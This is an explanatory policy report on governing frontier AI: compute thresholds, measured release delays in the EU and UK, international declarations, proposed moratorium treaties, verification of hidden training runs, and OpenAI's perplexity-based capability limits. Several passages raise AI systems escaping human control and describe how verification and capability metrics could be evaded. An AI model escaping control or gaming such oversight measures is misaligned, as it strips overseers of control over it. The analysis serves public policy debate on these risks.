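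Kaplan's article discusses a different measure, *pretraining loss*, which is how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. It tracks ability better than the amount of computing used does, because it improves when training methods improve. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so a developer could make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Tests of dangerous abilities are more direct, but a developer can't run them before training.

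The amount of computing used to train a model still works reasonably well as a first filter, partly because it spares small companies from rules that make no sense for them. But it should not be the only test. In the EU, the Commission can also designate a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous, provided it notices the danger. California has no such power, although *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day need further legislation. From 2027, according to California Legislature documents, the state's technology department will advise on redefining the law's scope, but any change will need a new law.

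### Do these rules delay new models?

Critics of regulation often warn that companies will withhold their best models from places with strict rules. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* is the most careful attempt to measure this. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares when each model reached the United States, the EU and the UK, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for any gap.

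Companies delayed or withheld about 41 releases (11%) in the EU and about 26 (7%) in the UK. The study counts 68 cases in all, so it apparently counts a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both places. It tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

The regulation in question was mostly data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. That does not rule out delays caused by the Act, because its duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data and were not yet enforceable. Figueiredo (2026) reports the same distinction in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. Smith, who cited the British figure as a warning about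 the agent clause, was probably right that regulation has delayed some models in Britain, but the rules responsible were mostly about privacy.

The study does not prove that regulation caused the delays. Companies rarely explain a late launch in full, and when they do, they are more comfortable blaming a regulator than admitting that the product was unfinished. The researchers therefore had to infer companies' motives, and they call their attributions tentative. The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, but the EU enforced its version more aggressively, took longer to explain how it applied to language models, and had more delays. This fits the view that regulation was responsible, and suggests that legal uncertainty can matter as much as strictness. However, the EU also has far more languages to support, which could also explain some of the delays.

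Companies also varied widely around these averages. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, more than any of the other companies. Most delays did not cut Europeans off from the best model available. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest at the time. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, although European programmers could use the model through their own software from the start.

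Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies released a model to the public in the United States and held it back from the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to Europeans' access than their own regulation. In June, Anthropic's European customers lost Fable 5 when the company switched it off because of an order from the US government.

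## Proposals for an international agreement

A national law applies only to companies and products within the country's jurisdiction, but an AI system that escaped human control in one country could harm all the others. Governments have discussed common rules since 2023 and have agreed several declarations and one binding convention, but none of these agreements limits how capable an AI system may be.

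### What governments have agreed since 2023

| Text | Who agreed to it | Binding? | Does it mention loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries, not including China, and the EU | No | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention, open since September 2024 | Signatories include the UK, the US and the EU | Yes, for states that ratify it, once in force | No |
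| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | No | No |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US, China and the UK | No | No |
| Norway and Finland's call, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | No | Yes |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Several governments and AI companies | No | Companies promise shutdown mechanisms |

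The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023) describes the Bletchley agreement as a call for global action on frontier AI. The agreement warned of "unintended issues of control", and it is still the only one of the four summit texts that both mentions this problem and has American and Chinese support. At Seoul, governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes to share information about models and incidents, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit*.

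The next two summits paid more attention to spreading AI's benefits. Britain said it had not signed the 2025 Paris statement because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security. The United States, which had not signed in Paris either, signed the New Delhi declaration, but that declaration relies on voluntary cooperation.

The Council of Europe convention requires states to ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national security, and each state can decide how to apply it to private companies. It could help someone treated unfairly by a public body's software, but it would not stop a company from training a dangerous model.

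The UN's scientific panel has warned about loss of control. But neither the panel nor the UN's annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance can make rules, and military AI is outside their remit.

Norway and Finland's statement goes further than the summit texts. It calls for mandatory testing before deployment, and for UN members to explore an international institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The United States and China are not among the countries backing it, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026).

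Seven weeks later, France published the Paris Call, which Canada signed alongside other governments and developers (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised mechanisms for shutting down their systems. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacks enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). That criticism is fair, since companies that broke their Seoul commitments faced few consequences.

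### Burnham's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, after the December 2026 meeting in Miami. Andy Burnham told Labour's conference that he would use the presidency to develop a "new global code" on AI, as Breese reported. On 30 November he called the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact. It would be based on the four principles he gave MPs that day, which cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office promised that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the Miami meeting.

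The G20 is a sensible place to start because it has the right members, but it has no inspectors or court and normally works by consensus. Its leaders endorsed a set of AI principles in 2019, with American and Chinese support, but it's hard to identify a frontier model that those principles delayed or changed. The institute's standards would need to be much more specific to have more effect.

Burnham is aiming for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow nearly sixfold in the year before that summit at the pace the AI Security Institute measured in May. Burnham accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards sooner, but he indicated that common international principles should come before a British AI bill.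 The EU, by contrast, did not wait for a global agreement. Waiting would reduce the risk of conflicting national rules, but it would also let reluctant G20 members delay British law.

The American position is the largest obstacle. Hours before Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" at the UN General Assembly, Trump told the same meeting that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, names China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and the tight timetable as further obstacles.

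Britain did not join Norway and Finland's call in September. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington partly to protect the institute's special access to American models. He thought Britain could sign anyway and offer to broker an agreement with the United States. In November Britain and Norway said they would look for ways to make their international initiatives reinforce each other, but the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations.

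### A code, a convention or a prohibition treaty

Burnham's code is the mildest of three proposals for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety and security during the presidency. Stan reported that the MPs and peers who backed Alex Sobel's bill want Burnham to use the G20 to seek an international agreement against superintelligence.

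Suppose a company discovers during training that its new model can do most of the work of designing a better one. Under a code, the company would be expected to tell its government and let independent experts in. If it did neither, other governments could complain. According to UK Parliament, an MP asked in July 2025 what ministers were doing to make companies honour their Seoul promises, and the minister replied that the government expected companies to "stand by their agreements". A code would probably leave ministers in much the same position.

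A convention could require each state that ratified it to pass laws on reporting and testing. The company would then have a legal duty to disclose what it had found, and its government would be obliged to other governments to enforce that duty. The company might still be allowed to continue if its safeguards met the agreed standard. The committee has not yet said what its convention should contain, so it could be stricter or weaker than this.

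A prohibition treaty would require the government to stop a company's work once it crossed the treaty's limit, however good the company's safeguards were. The treaty described in ControlAI's draft of the British bill would ban superintelligence worldwide, restrict its precursors, provide for inspection and enforcement, and allow members to put pressure on countries that stayed out. The bill would require ministers to hold an international meeting on the subject at least twice a year. It names Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as governments to consult. It includes China only under "other states", although a ban would need China's participation much more than New Zealand's.

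### Would a moratorium work like earlier treaties?

Parliament's fullest discussion of a moratorium took place in the House of Lords on 29 January 2026. Lord Hunt, who opened the debate, and Lord Clement-Jones cited earlier treaties between rival countries as precedents. The minister who replied took no position on a moratorium.

Lord Hunt's main example was the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined. The convention is also a good model for a technology with peaceful uses. It lists chemicals by how dangerous they are, and factories that handle more than set amounts must declare them and accept inspections. An AI treaty could apply similar rules to large collections of chips.

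But governments banned chemical weapons after seeing them used for most of a century, and after many armies had concluded that they were not very useful. Even then, formal talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and the countries closest to building it think it would be extremely useful.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have cheated. International investigators found that Syria used chlorine after it joined in 2013, and Britain held Russia responsible for the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. The convention is still worth having because it has led to the destruction of all the stockpiles its members declared. A superintelligence treaty would have much less room for error. If its supporters are right that nobody could control a superintelligence, a single successful violation could cause a catastrophe.

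Lord Clement-Jones preferred the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to Hansard, he said that every country signed it within two years, during the Cold War, but the last few countries did not join until 2009. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed in September 1987, and the protocol took effect in January 1989. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

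The real history is still encouraging. A general agreement to cooperate on research came first, in 1985, and binding cuts followed two years later. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and later set up a fund to help poorer ones comply. An AI convention could grow in the same way from a modest code. The supply of AI chips is at least as concentrated as the production of those chemicals was, since one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips themselves. (Taiwan is not a UN member, so a treaty would need some special arrangement to include it.)

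The Montreal Protocol had two advantages that an AI treaty would lack. First, industry could develop substitutes for the banned chemicals, whereas people want superintelligence because they think nothing else could do the same things. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold might provide some of the benefits, though probably not the military ones. Second, violations could be detected in the atmosphere, whereas nothing comparable would reveal a secret training run. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas, and later traced much of it to eastern China.

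### American opposition and one-sided restraint

Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because Trump's government would not regulate AI and would probably obstruct others that tried. Trump's UN speech eight months later supports her prediction. Narrower agreements may still be possible. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was only an understanding between two leaders, one of whom was about to leave office, but it shows that the two countries can agree on human control when the subject is specific enough.

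Lord Markham, a Conservative, worried about a "one-sided moratorium" that would bind the West but not North Korea or al-Qaeda. He argued that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, and that whoever built it first would probably win everything. He wanted heavy investment in monitoring and kill switches, which Britain could offer to the world.

His worry about restraint by one side is well founded, but Lord Hunt had asked about an international moratorium and cited Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, who had said he would favour a pause if other companies and countries joined. A treaty could include that condition by taking effect only after certain countries ratified it, but it might then never come into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries and is still not in force, although nearly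 all countries have stopped testing.

A terrorist group such as al-Qaeda is unlikely to build the first superintelligence as long as frontier training needs enormous data centres. It is more likely to download an open-weight model or steal a closed one, so a treaty would need rules on publishing and protecting model weights as well as on training.

### What verification would require

After talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Lord Tarassenko told peers that a moratorium would be "unenforceable". Lord Strasburger accepted that a moratorium would be even harder to enforce than to agree on, but called a moratorium and binding regulation "our only hope". The difficulty of enforcement depends largely on how many chips a forbidden project needs.

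Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip launched in 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a well-run training project. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it does about 3.5 × 10²¹. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, would therefore need

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000 chips.

With cooling and other equipment, these chips would use roughly 40 megawatts, about as much electricity as 130,000 British homes. Satellites and power companies can find a site of that size. An inspectorate could also record chips as they leave the factory and check that they stay where their owners say they are.

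However, millions of chips are already in use, and governments have lost track of some of them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. The upper part of that range would be enough for several training runs of this size.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, because a data centre can serve customers one month and train a new model the next. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a record of the model's weights, and that the developer keep a log of the training run. Inspectors would compare records from a sample of chips with the log, and repeat small parts of the training to see whether the results matched. They could then detect a hidden run without watching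 every chip constantly.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) found that countries could eventually use six largely independent methods to check whether AI projects that use thousands of chips comply with an agreement. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Using several methods together would make cheating much harder, since a government might disable a device but fail to silence an engineer. But many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

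That limit matters because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that better methods cut it about sixfold a year. If that continued, the ability that took 29,000 chips at the start would take about 4,800 after one year, 800 after two and 130 after three. A project with 130 chips would fit in one room and use less power than a large supermarket. The trend may not hold for three years, and a more capable system would need more chips to begin with. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan still describes computing as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Counting chips might therefore reveal the first dangerous project but miss later copies of it.

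A treaty could respond by lowering its compute threshold. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. These rules would affect many university laboratories and small companies, and inspectors would find it much harder to check compliance with the research restrictions than with the limits on chips.

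On-site inspection has worked between rivals. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, American and Soviet inspectors were stationed outside each other's missile plants for 13 years. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. Missiles are easier to inspect than AI because an inspector can measure a missile without learning how to build it, whereas an inspector who could examine a model's weights might be able to steal them. Inspection also depends on political will. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection of another member.

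### A limit based on predicting text

Inspectors would need to know which AI systems count as too capable. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass people. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing the next one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

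The suggested measure, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word-piece. Its perplexity is

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability it gave to the word-piece that actually came next. A model that always gave the right answer a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better.

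Perplexity is convenient for an inspector because it takes little compute to measure, it is a single number, and a developer can track it during training.

However, perplexity is a poor way to compare models with people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models were better than humans at predicting the next word-piece, and those models were plainly not superintelligent. The companies would have to decide what perplexity indicated dangerous ability, and there is no established way to do this.

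Kaplan replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without breaching the limit.

These objections are convincing even though Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but they apply mainly to the choice of measure. Companies could keep OpenAI's idea of requiring stronger safeguards at each level and define the levels by a combination of perplexity, total training compute and tests of hacking or automated research. A developer would find it harder to make a model more capable while staying at a low level on all of these measures.

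A pact between companies would be voluntary and would do little to restrain developers that refused to join, including those in China. Competition law might also block the pact, since it generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Governments could solve that problem by approving the agreement or writing the limits into law, but the American government would have to cooperate.
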